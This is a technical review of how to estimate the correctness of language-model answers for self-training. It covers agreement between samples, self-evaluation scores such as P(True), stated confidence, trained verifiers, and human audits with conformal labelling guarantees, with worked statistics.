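A sentence encoder turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar topics get similar lists. Grouping answers by these lists tends to merge "The capital is Paris" with "The capital is Madrid", because they share a topic and most of their words. Entailment models tend to make the opposite error, putting answers that belong together in different groups.

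Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to compare answers to the same question. Its best version reached an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method. The training pairs came from sampled answers that another model had marked as right or wrong against reference answers. Training therefore required gold labels, though from a different dataset than the ones used for testing.

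A contradiction in a single clause is harder to handle in long answers. If two biographies agree on nine facts but give different birthplaces, neither entails the other, so the method treats them as if they described two different people. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split long texts into single claims. For each claim in a biography, a model writes questions that the claim would answer. The original model answers each question three more times, and the claim's score is the average semantic entropy over its questions. This gives a confidence score for each claim rather than one for the whole text, so whoever selects pseudo-labels must still decide how many doubtful claims a text may contain.

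Overlapping answers may have no single correct grouping. Suppose four of ten samples recommend amoxicillin for an infection, three recommend ampicillin and three recommend ibuprofen. Amoxicillin and ampicillin are both penicillins, so the agreement is 0.4 if answers are grouped by drug and 0.7 if they are grouped by drug class. *Calibrated?* (2026), a paper on medical questions, acknowledges that several groupings can be valid, depending on phrasing and level of abstraction. The paper's judge is prompted to group answers that recommend the same drug or the same drug class, which doesn't determine whether the agreement in this example is 0.4 or 0.7.

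The order of comparisons can matter as well. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a claim joins a group if it matches at least one member. A judge that makes small errors can then link claim A to B and B to C even though A and C clearly differ. The method includes a second step to break up large groups.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that splitting one answer into several groups lowers the agreement, while merging different answers raises it. For selection, wrong merges are more dangerous because they can push a doubtful label over the threshold. The same paper cites audits in which language models grouped answers to short factual questions with about 94% accuracy, mainly erring by splitting up wordy refusals. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs of answers that a small entailment model had merged and found that 8% of the merges were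 clearly wrong. On two sets of short-answer questions, replacing exact matching with this model lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based score by 1.1 to 2.6 points. Exact matching may therefore be better when answers are only a few words long.

### When the commonest answer is wrong

More samples reduce the sampling error, but they don't always make the majority answer more accurate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show why for questions with two possible answers. Let ρ be the chance that one sample is right, and let m be odd so that there are no ties. The error depends on two quantities:

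- B is 1 if the model's commonest answer is wrong, and 0 if it is right. The commonest answer is the one that would win with unlimited samples, so B is 1 when ρ is below 0.5.
- V is the chance that the majority answer among m samples differs from the commonest answer.

If the commonest answer is right, the majority is wrong only when it differs from it, which has probability V. If the commonest answer is wrong, the majority is wrong unless it differs, which has probability 1 − V. A single formula covers both cases:

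chance that the majority is wrong = B + (1 − 2B) × V

For the majority to differ from the commonest answer, that answer's share must fall from its expected value to below one half. The distance is |ρ − 0.5|. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of independent draws strays from its expected value, then gives

V ≤ exp(−2m × (ρ − 0.5)²)

So V shrinks exponentially as m grows, while B doesn't depend on m at all. The exact chances that the majority is right are:

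| Samples | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

When ρ is 0.4, each additional pair of samples makes the pseudo-label less likely to be correct. In a pool where ρ is 0.6 for 80% of the questions and 0.4 for the rest, the purity of the majority answers rises from 56% with one sample to 71% with 25, and approaches a limit of 80% as the number of samples grows.

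The samples can't show which questions belong in the right-hand column. Suppose a model answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time to each of two questions, and the correct answer is "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. Both questions produce samples with the same distribution, so the agreement, the gap and the entropy have the same distributions too, and no formula applied to the samples can distinguish the questions. Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude that this part of the error is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision, and they treat agreement only as a measure of how stable the vote is. Gold labels for a random sample of questions would show how often the most common answer is wrong, but not which of the remaining questions it is wrong for.

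With more than two possible answers, the right one can be the most common even if it appears in less than half of the samples. If it has a probability of 0.4 and six wrong answers have 0.1 each, drawing more samples makes it more likely that the most common answer is right. The argument about unlabelled data still applies, because a wrong answer could instead be the one with a probability of 0.4.

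Agreement is therefore useful only to the extent that models are right more often when their samples agree. The mathematics does not guarantee this, so it has to be checked for each model and kind of question.

### How accurate high-agreement answers are

In *MILES*, Tong and Gong (2026) describe a system that leaves the language model unchanged and builds a memory of useful reasoning instructions from questions on which the model's samples agree, using the majority answers as pseudo-labels. They drew ten samples per question from GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, and checked the pseudo-labels against the gold labels.

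| Questions | Coverage | Purity | Majority accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 442 of 500 | 96.8% | 89.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 18 of 30 | 94.4% | 59.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 17 of 30 | 76.5% | 53.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 159 of 198 | 79.9% | 72.0% |
| MMLU-Pro Physics | 181 of 200 | 88.4% | 83.0% |
| MMLU-Pro Engineering | 165 of 200 | 83.0% | 72.3% |

Selecting by agreement raised purity on all six sets. The gain was largest on the two sets from AIME, a school mathematics competition, but those sets are very small. The 76.5% purity is 13 correct labels out of 17, with a 95% interval from 53% to 90%.

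Agreement filtered out a smaller share of the errors on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, than on MATH-500. If 72.0% of all the majority answers on GPQA-Diamond were right, about 55 were wrong, and more than half of those (32) were among the 159 answers that passed. On MATH-500, only about a quarter of the wrong answers passed (14 of 54). The model seems to repeat the same wrong answer more often on the science questions, and agreement can't detect such errors.

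The threshold also varied between the sets, because Tong and Gong put it slightly below the model's single-solution accuracy on a small number of labelled questions. On AIME 2025 that accuracy was about 45%, so an answer could probably pass with only half of the samples agreeing on it. A fixed threshold of 0.8 would have given lower coverage there and perhaps higher purity.

Removing the wrong labels made no clear difference to the system's accuracy on AIME 2025, which was 60.3% when it learned from all the selected questions and 60.0% when it learned only from those with correct pseudo-labels. Only four labels were wrong, so this is weak evidence that such errors are harmless. The labels were used to train small components that choose instructions, so the result may not apply to training the language model itself.

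### Temperature and dependence between samples

Agreement depends on the sampling temperature, just as token probabilities do. If a model answers with a single token and gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4 at a temperature of 1, the expected share of "yes" samples is 0.69 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.84 at 0.25. Near zero, every sample is "yes". Agreement is then 1 for every question, so it cannot be used to select among them. When the model reasons before answering, the temperature affects every token of the reasoning, and no simple formula gives the effect on the final answer.

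The studies above sampled at different temperatures. Lyu and colleagues used 0.4 and tested no other value, Wang and colleagues (2022) used 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model, and Wang and colleagues (2026) used 0.8. An agreement of 0.8 means something different at each temperature, so a threshold from one study can't simply be reused in another. Wang and colleagues (2022) found that the accuracy of the vote changed little with temperature, but this doesn't imply that agreement is also stable, because the same answer can win with 55% of the samples or with 95%.

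Tong and Gong report sampling GPT-4.1-mini at a temperature of 0, which should make the ten samples almost identical. The samples still disagreed on many questions, possibly because small numerical differences between runs can change a token and everything after it. Agreement in their experiments may therefore reflect sensitivity to such differences more than the model's probabilities at an ordinary temperature.

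The formulas for sampling error also assume independent samples. Separate random draws from the same model and prompt are independent, but samples that share their opening steps, or that come from a search for the most probable texts, are not. If the correlation between any two samples is 0.2, ten of them give about as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or 3.6, independent ones. Wang and colleagues (2022) saw a related effect with UL2, a small Google model, on algebra questions. A vote over ten random samples was right 25.3% of the time, compared with 21.2% for ten solutions from a search for probable texts. They attribute the difference to the search producing less varied solutions.

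Ten samples drawn independently can still share a mistake because they all come from the same model and prompt. If the wording of the question misleads the model, most of the samples may be wrong in the same way. This is the case where B is 1, and drawing more samples from the same model only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Changing the prompt or the model can expose some of these errors. In *Anchor and Check*, a method that compares answers across prompts and models scored 2.3 points higher than semantic entropy with ten samples, while raising the number of samples from five to ten brought no improvement. However, different models can also share errors because they are often trained on similar text.

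## The model's judgement of its own answer as confidence

Self-evaluation can work with a single answer, whereas agreement needs several full samples per question and a reliable way to tell which answers match. In self-evaluation, a program shows the model its own output, asks whether the answer is correct, and uses the reply as the confidence score. The output may run to hundreds of tokens, but the reply can be a single token, for which a language model gives a clear probability.

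### Asking whether the answer is true

The best-known version is P(True), which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested on models from the AI company Anthropic. The prompt repeats the question, shows a sampled answer, offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and stops just before the choice. The program then reads the probabilities of the two options. If other tokens take some of the probability, it can rescale:

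P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Suppose the proposed answer to the birdseed problem is 90 cups, and the model assigns a probability of 0.72 to (A) True and 0.18 to (B) False. P(True) is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80. The model chooses between the same two options whether the proposed answer is just "90 cups" or a 150-token solution, so the probability isn't split among different wordings. But P(True) is still based only on the model's next-token probabilities, and experiments are needed to show whether it matches the chance that the answer is right.

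Kadavath and colleagues tested pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters on tasks ranging from trivia and arithmetic to short computer programs. P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5 when the prompt contained no solved examples, but it was reasonably well calibrated with 20. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so they mostly changed the scale of the scores and not their order. Each example needs a gold label, but most projects can obtain 20. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more accurate than the average answer, and this difference grew with model size.

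Showing the model five of its samples before asking about one of them also helped. The gain was large for short answers and smaller for programs and maths solutions. This version combines self-evaluation with agreement, because the samples show how often an answer recurs, and it requires generating five samples per question.

Training on human feedback made the probabilities much less calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three sets of questions. The same temperature would lower a P(True) of 0.99 to 0.86. It would not change the order of the answers, because there are only two options.

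### Other ways to ask

A model can also write out its confidence, as "85%" or "very likely". Before answering a question, it can predict whether it will get it right. Developers can train an estimator, often a small function that takes the model's internal values as input and returns a score. These methods overlap, since most predictions made before answering come from a trained estimator.

| Score | Access needed | Gold labels needed | Extra cost per answer |
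|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | Token probabilities | None, or a few as examples | One run that reads the answer and returns one token |
| Stated confidence | Text only | None | A few tokens, or a second short run |
| Prediction before answering | Text only, or internal values if trained | None, or thousands if trained | One run that reads the question |
| Trained estimator | Internal values, and often the weights | Typically thousands | Very little once trained |

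If a company doesn't release token probabilities, users can ask the true-or-false question several times and count the "true" replies, though this costs more. A prediction made before answering gives each question only one score, so it can't help users choose between a sample that ends in 90 cups and one that ends in 91. But it can help them avoid sampling answers to questions that the model will probably get wrong.

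### Confidence in words and numbers

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared these scores on five models trained with human feedback. It used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA (trivia), 1,000 from SciQ (science exams) and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. The table gives the ECE for GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT.

| Score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
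|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer, estimated from ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True), estimated from samples | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Stated confidence, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Stated confidence, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

Tian and colleagues concluded that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the model's own probabilities. Asking for four guesses, each with a probability, often improved calibration further, perhaps because it makes the model consider alternatives. The results for Claude 1 and Llama-2 were less consistent.

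The first row actually measures agreement. Tian and colleagues couldn't read the token probabilities of most of the models, so they counted equivalent answers among ten samples instead. The result therefore seems to conflict with that of Lyu and colleagues, who found agreement better calibrated than stated confidence in most cases. The tasks may explain the difference, since Lyu and colleagues used reasoning problems, while Tian and colleagues mostly asked for short factual answers without reasoning.

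Stated confidence helped much less with ranking than with calibration. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, where higher is better. For GPT-3.5-turbo, switching from sample counts to a stated confidence with one guess raised this area from 0.869 to 0.879 on TriviaQA but lowered it from 0.752 to 0.744 on SciQ. For Claude 1 on TriviaQA, it fell from 0.915 to 0.839. The better calibration would have been little help to someone selecting the top 10% of answers.

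Numbers worked about as well as phrases such as "almost certain", which Tian and colleagues converted to probabilities using a survey of 123 people. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), however, found that in situations that called for uncertainty, the model it studied wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time in words and 80% of the time on a numerical scale.

More recent models differ widely in calibration. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an OpenAI model stated a confidence of about 98 out of 100 and was right about 82% of the time. If nearly every answer scores 98, a threshold of 95 removes almost nothing and purity stays near 82%. An Anthropic model in the same study was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

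*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tests models on labelling texts, a task close to pseudo-labelling. The median ECE of stated confidence was between 0.066 and 0.075 for three recent Claude models, but above 0.157 for the other 16 language models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

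### What 99 questions can show

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compares three scores on the same 100 TriviaQA questions, minus one dropped because its answer was disputed. DeepSeek Flash got 9 of the remaining 99 wrong and Claude Sonnet 5 got 8 wrong. The table gives the AUROC for each score.

| Score | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
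|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Confidence stated in a second call | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three further samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |

Meyer and colleagues call the second score P(True), but the model writes it as a number, so it is another form of stated confidence.

With so few errors, a single answer can change the AUROC substantially. DeepSeek gave nine wrong answers, and moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower its AUROC by 1/9, or about 0.11. The differences between the first two rows are much smaller and may well be noise. The gap between stated confidence and agreement is about as large as the change from moving one or two wrong answers in this way. The gap appeared in both models, which makes it more credible, but they answered the same questions.

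Agreement was also at a disadvantage here because three samples allow only four possible scores, so many answers tie. All three samples supported the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Meyer and colleagues take this as a sign of shared misconceptions. Some cases could also be due to chance, since an answer with a probability of 0.7 appears in all three samples 34% of the time.

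DeepSeek's stated confidence helped identify errors that agreement missed. An AUROC of 0.956 means that the nine errors ranked, on average, below 95.6% of the correct answers. Even if the four unanimous errors accounted for the entire 4.4% shortfall, they would still rank, on average, below about 90% of the correct answers (1 − 9 × 0.044 / 4). The stated number may carry information that repeated sampling lacks, or it may just measure the same uncertainty more finely than three samples can.

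Meyer and colleagues also kept the answers fixed and changed the confidence prompt. One version asked for the probability of being correct on a scale from 0 to 100, and another for the probability of being wrong. Compared with the original second call, these changes moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. The upper figure equals DeepSeek's error rate. A threshold is therefore meaningful only for the exact prompt used to set it.

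The gold labels were another source of error. Exact matching first marked 14 of DeepSeek's answers wrong, but four of them were correct, for example "Hazell" where the reference answer was "James Hazell", and a fifth was an answer to the disputed question. Meyer and colleagues checked only the apparent errors, so they would not have noticed a wrong answer that matched a faulty reference.

### Predicting accuracy before answering

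Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model, through an added output, to predict the share that were correct. The largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.624 on the school maths problems in GSM8K and 0.606 on a passage-completion task. Training on passages, arithmetic and programming as well raised the AUROC to 0.752 on GSM8K and 0.853 on passage completion. The gain on passage completion is less surprising, because the training data now included passages.

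A predictor like this could learn only which questions are hard for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. On trivia questions that only the first model got right, its average prediction was 0.46, compared with 0.41 on questions that only the second got right. The second model's averages on the same two sets were 0.41 and 0.48. The predictions therefore contained some information about the particular model, but the effect was small.

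Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, looked more closely at what such training teaches. They trained ten small open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic, which the models answered without written reasoning. Yax and colleagues could therefore read two quantities directly from the option probabilities:

- **Accuracy** is the probability of the correct option.
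- **Concentration** is the entropy score from the previous section, calculated from exact probabilities instead of samples.

The two can be far apart, as these examples with four options show:

| Probabilities, with the correct option first | Accuracy | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

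Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy, the training target (0.04, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training data. The comparison isn't exact, because the trained score came from a probe, a simple function of the network's internal values, rather than from a written number.

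On medical questions, however, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They were high when the model consistently chose the right option, but also on many questions where it consistently chose the same wrong one. In arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with concentration (0.84). The arithmetic test used easy multiplication problems that closely resembled those in training, whereas the medical test used new specialties such as ophthalmology.

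Yax and colleagues then tested every model on every dataset. Predictions from models trained on arithmetic still tracked accuracy on arithmetic, but they tracked concentration on medicine and science. Across about 38,600 test questions, predictions tended to be closer to accuracy for questions similar to the training data and closer to concentration for the rest. The link with concentration also appeared earlier in training than the link with accuracy. The models seem to learn a general measure of how concentrated their answers are, and later learn how accurate they are on particular kinds of question.

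A predictor that tracks concentration can't catch confident errors. If a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97, the predictor gives it the same score as a correct answer with a probability of 0.97. Agreement has the same problem. The predictor could still be useful, because after training it needs only one run per question, while agreement needs ten. On unfamiliar questions, though, it is probably an approximation to agreement and not an independent check on it. Gold labels can correct confident errors on familiar topics, but self-training is most useful where such labels are scarce.

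Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect its own errors of this kind, since a network can store a false belief as firmly as a true one. Their experiment doesn't settle this, because none of the models was large and all had to predict their accuracy before answering, without any reasoning. They therefore had less to examine than a model that sees a worked answer.

### Training a model to state its confidence

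Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trained models to state a confidence after answering. The model writes an answer, then "Confidence:", then a number from 0 to N, where N is 100 in the main version. The loss uses the probability qᵢ of each possible number i:

loss = sum over i of qᵢ × (y − i/N)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the true chance of being correct is η and the model always states p. The expected loss is then

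η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = (p − η)² + η(1 − η)

Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals η. If η is 0.7, for example, stating 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.21 and stating 1 gives 0.30. The training data need only a label marking each answer as right or wrong, not gold confidence scores. About 2,000 labelled answers were enough, and training took four minutes on four GPUs.

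Li and colleagues trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine several facts, and tested on it and four other datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average results were:

| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.277 | 0.592 |
| P(True), without training | 0.343 | 0.669 |
| Stated confidence after ConfTuner | 0.108 | 0.674 |

ConfTuner was much better calibrated than P(True) but ranked answers only about as well. On TriviaQA it ranked them worse, with an AUROC of 0.682 compared with 0.775. It is therefore more useful for keeping answers above a fixed confidence threshold than for keeping the most confident 10%. When the model stated its confidence before the answer instead of after it, the ECE rose to 0.177 and the AUROC fell to 0.643.

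Calibration also depended on the training data, as one would expect from the results of Yax and colleagues. Training on GSM8K instead of HotpotQA improved calibration on GSM8K but raised the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.041 to 0.231. A project with labels for one kind of question can't assume that the scores will be as well calibrated on another.

### Can a model check its own work?

An obvious objection to self-evaluation is that it is circular, because the same network generates and evaluates the answer. Whatever caused an error in the answer may also affect the evaluation, and the network may be biased towards its own text.

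The evidence that models favour their own answers is mixed. Among 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight preferred their own outputs, nine were biased against them, and three showed almost no bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies, but replaced the judge's own wrong response with a wrong response from another model. Much of the apparent favouritism remained, so that part could not depend on who wrote the text. On average, the judge's uncertainty about hard questions explained 89.6% of the measured effect.

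A more serious problem is that a model can make the same mistake when judging an answer as it made when giving it. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models questions about medical images and asked each to judge its own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71% of the wrong answers. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and accepts 90% of its correct answers along with 71% of its wrong ones. Selecting the accepted answers then raises purity only from 60% to 66%. If the model accepted 20% of its wrong answers instead, purity would be 87%.

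Jin and colleagues also had every model judge the others' errors, without saying which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, all six models were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At the lower figure, a judge that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept 78% of its own. Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, because 79% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it. These were small open models on a difficult kind of question. Five models that Jin and colleagues also tested on general images accepted fewer wrong answers there.

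The main reply is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Finding a number that satisfies x³ + x = 30 takes searching, but checking that 3 works only requires calculating 27 + 3. Kadavath and colleagues saw some support for this, because self-evaluation improved with model size even though larger models also make subtler errors.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested the idea on 37 models and nine sets of problems. They measured the gain in purity from selection, which is the accuracy of the answers a judge accepted minus the accuracy of all the answers. The gains were largest on mathematical and logical problems, as the reply predicts. But they were smallest when models judged their own answers. More accurate models did not gain more from judging their own answers, and they were more likely to accept their own wrong ones.

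One explanation, from Lu and colleagues, is that reasoning models already check their work while they write, which leaves fewer errors for a second check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' outputs, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when the judge came from a different model family. But *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of one leaderboard which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors.

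Checking works best when the model has to answer a smaller question than the original. Jin and colleagues had the model compare its answer with a rival answer, identify one visible difference between them, and look for that difference in the image without seeing either answer. In a first test, this caught 24% of the wrong answers the model had accepted and overturned 12% of the correct ones, so it rejected wrong answers at twice the rate of correct ones but still missed most of the errors.

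### Three kinds of mistake

Whether self-evaluation catches an error depends on whether the model can do something as judge that it did not do when answering. Arithmetic slips are the easiest to catch. Suppose a solution to the birdseed problem adds 31, 31 and 28 and gets 91. The judge can subtract 28 from 91, get 63, and see that 31 + 31 is 62. If the slip was random, even repeating the addition would probably expose it. But the judge needs room to calculate, and basic P(True) allows only one token for the verdict. A prompt that asks for written reasoning before the verdict removes this limit but takes more compute.

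A common misconception is much harder to catch. If a model has learned that people use only 10% of their brains, it will probably give that answer and then judge it to be true, because both steps draw on the same learned error. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.775 on TriviaQA and 0.703 on GSM8K, but only 0.519 on TruthfulQA, which is close to chance. Models can sometimes detect that a question is misleading. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 stated lower confidence on TruthfulQA than on the other two datasets that Tian and colleagues used, but lower confidence across a whole dataset doesn't show which answers are wrong.

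A model asked for a source may produce a plausible author, title and year for a paper that does not exist. If the same model then judges the citation only by how likely it sounds, it will probably accept it. A better check is to give the model the title alone and ask several times who wrote the paper and when. Invented details often change from one sample to the next, although a famous name in the right field may come up every time. Real but obscure papers may also fail this test, because the model never learned their details. Searching a library catalogue would settle most cases, but that evidence would come from outside the model.

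## Human judgement as a check on pseudo-labels

A library catalogue can expose an invented citation because it holds information that the model lacks. People who know a subject, or have time to look things up, can do the same for many other kinds of output. They can help self-training in three ways:

- **Review:** people judge every output before the model trains on it.
- **Audit:** people judge a random part of what a confidence score has selected, to estimate its purity.
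- **Gold labels:** people label a few examples, and a program uses these to set a threshold or to train a second model that checks the rest.

A person who knows the answer can reveal an error that the model repeats in every sample, and so can a reference answer or a program that tests the output. All three add information from outside the model, which agreement between samples and self-evaluation cannot do.

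The verifier's knowledge limits what the model can learn this way. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses models that repeatedly retrain on their own outputs, filtered by a verifier. Filtering helps at first, but in the long run the model converges to the verifier's knowledge, including its biases.

Having people review every pseudo-label is expensive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to judge each answer about a long text, and paid them $1.50 to $3 per judgement. At those rates, 100,000 answers would take 5,000 hours and cost at least $150,000. Checking a worked solution may still cost less than writing one, but self-training is meant to avoid paying for a human judgement on every example.

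### Auditing a random sample

Auditing 300 labels at three minutes each takes 15 hours, however many labels the score has selected. If the true error rate is p, the chance that the auditors find no errors is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. If they find none, the error rate is therefore below about 1% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 labels without an error.

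If the auditors find 12 errors, the estimated error rate is 4%, with a 95% interval from 2.3% to 6.9% by Wilson's method. Among 10,000 selected labels, that interval corresponds to between 230 and 690 wrong ones, of which the auditors have identified only 12.

The audit sample has to come from the selected labels, because the error rate in the whole pool is usually higher. Repeating an audit until a sample contains no errors makes that result weak evidence of a low error rate. With a true error rate of 1%, a sample of 300 contains no errors about 5% of the time, so ten such audits have about a 40% chance of producing at least one sample with no errors.

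Each training round needs a new audit, because the new model may change old labels and push new ones over the threshold. Suppose the first round selects 10,000 labels, 4% of them wrong, and the second round keeps these and adds 5,000 more, 20% of them wrong. The overall error rate is now 9.3%, but the increase can't be detected from the first audit. At 300 judgements per audit, five rounds require only 1,500 judgements.

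### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

An audit measures purity after selection. Gold labels can also be used to choose a threshold that meets a target error rate. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, do this with a method called Conformal Labeling. People label a random sample of n examples, the calibration set, and the program counts how many of the model's labels for them are wrong (n₀). For any possible threshold, it then estimates the error rate among the labels that would pass:

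estimated error rate = m × (n₀ + 1)/(n + 1) × p / k

Here m is the number of unlabelled examples, k is how many of their labels would pass, and p is roughly the share of wrong calibration labels that would pass. The program accepts as many labels as it can while keeping this estimate at or below the target.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 calibration labels are wrong and the pool has 10,000 examples, so about 2,000 of its labels should be wrong. If a threshold accepts 10% of the wrong calibration labels and 6,000 pool labels, the estimated error rate among the accepted pool labels is about 200/6,000, or 3.3%. If a lower threshold accepts 20% and 7,000, the estimate is about 400/7,000, or 5.7%, which is above a 5% target.

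Huang and colleagues prove that the expected error rate among accepted labels is at most the target if the calibration and pool examples are drawn independently from the same distribution and the calibration labels are correct. The confidence score doesn't have to be calibrated, but a poor one reduces coverage. On the ImageNet photo collection, with a target of 5%, the method accepted 64% of the correct labels when it used the top class probability, but only 12% when it used a score that ranked labels poorly.

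The method also works for language models. Qwen3-32B, an open model, answered 21.4% of the multiple-choice questions in the MMLU benchmark incorrectly. With a target error rate of 10%, the method accepted 72% of the model's answers, and 10.0% of those were wrong on average. On hard competition maths, with a target of 2.5%, the method kept 95% of a smaller Qwen model's correct answers when it used agreement as the score, and 27% when it used a score based on token probabilities. Part of that gap is because the majority answers were more accurate to begin with.

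The guarantee covers the average error rate over many repetitions, but most projects select their labels only once. In the MMLU experiment with 1,000 calibration labels, 48% of runs exceeded the 10% target, though only a tenth of all runs exceeded 11.4%. With ten calibration labels, a tenth of runs exceeded 21.4%. Even when the overall error rate meets the target, the rate for some subjects can be higher, as it was for MMLU's machine learning questions. Keeping every subject below the target requires calibration labels for each one.

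When Huang and colleagues calibrated on ordinary photographs and then labelled artificially brightened ones, the error rate rose to almost 12%, above the 10% target. Self-training can create a similar mismatch by itself. After one round, the model has trained on its own labels for part of the pool but not on the calibration set, so its confidence on the pool is no longer comparable with its confidence on the calibration set. A fresh audit of the selected labels avoids this problem because it samples them directly.

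*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) gives a different guarantee. Its method sends the uncertain examples to experts and keeps the model's labels for the rest. With high probability, the error rate of the complete dataset stays below a target. The guarantee treats the dataset as fixed, so the examples need not come from any particular distribution. The only randomness is in which examples the method picks for the experts to label when it sets the uncertainty threshold.

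The error rate among the model's own labels can still exceed the target, because the expert labels count as error-free and lower the average. If experts label 400 of 1,000 examples, a 5% target allows 50 errors among the other 600, an error rate of 8.3%. This matters to anyone who trains only on the pseudo-labels. The overall figure is reliable for training on the complete dataset, but that requires paying for the expert labels.

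### Training a verifier on few labels

Gold labels can also be used to train a second model to recognize correct solutions. In *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026) started from 200 maths problems with known answers. A language model with half a billion parameters attempted each one, and a program marked the solution "true" if its final answer matched the gold label and "false" if not. They then trained a copy of the model, the verifier, to predict this mark from the problem, the reasoning and the answer.

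The original model next generated solutions to 100,000 problems without gold labels. The verifier classified 34,731 of the solutions as true, and Kato and colleagues kept roughly the most confident tenth, measured by the entropy of the verifier's prediction. They then trained the original model on these solutions and the 200 labelled problems.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2% |
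| 200 gold labels | 26.6% |
| 200 gold labels and all 100,000 solutions | 25.6% |
| 200 gold labels and the 34,731 judged true | 27.4% |
| 200 gold labels and the 2,911 most confident of these | 30.1% |
| 3,000 gold labels | 30.6% |

With the verifier and the confidence filter, 200 labels did almost as well as 3,000. But the method also used 500 labelled validation problems to decide when to stop training and how strict to make the filter, so it used closer to 700 gold labels in total. The test set had only 500 problems, so an accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about two points. In a second experiment, a larger model wrote short programs to answer questions about images. The gain was smaller, from 51.8% with 200 labels to 54.1% with the filtered programs added.

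Kato and colleagues argue that a separate verifier is more reliable than the generator's own confidence, which tends to be too high. They did not try selecting solutions by the generator's confidence, so the size of any advantage is unknown. They compared two scores from the verifier. Selecting by its token probability barely improved purity, while selecting by its entropy improved purity sharply once only the top tenth of solutions remained. If the verifier had divided all its probability between "true" and "false", both scores would have ranked the accepted solutions identically. The difference must therefore come from the probability it gave to other tokens, so it is hard to say whether the result would hold for another verifier.

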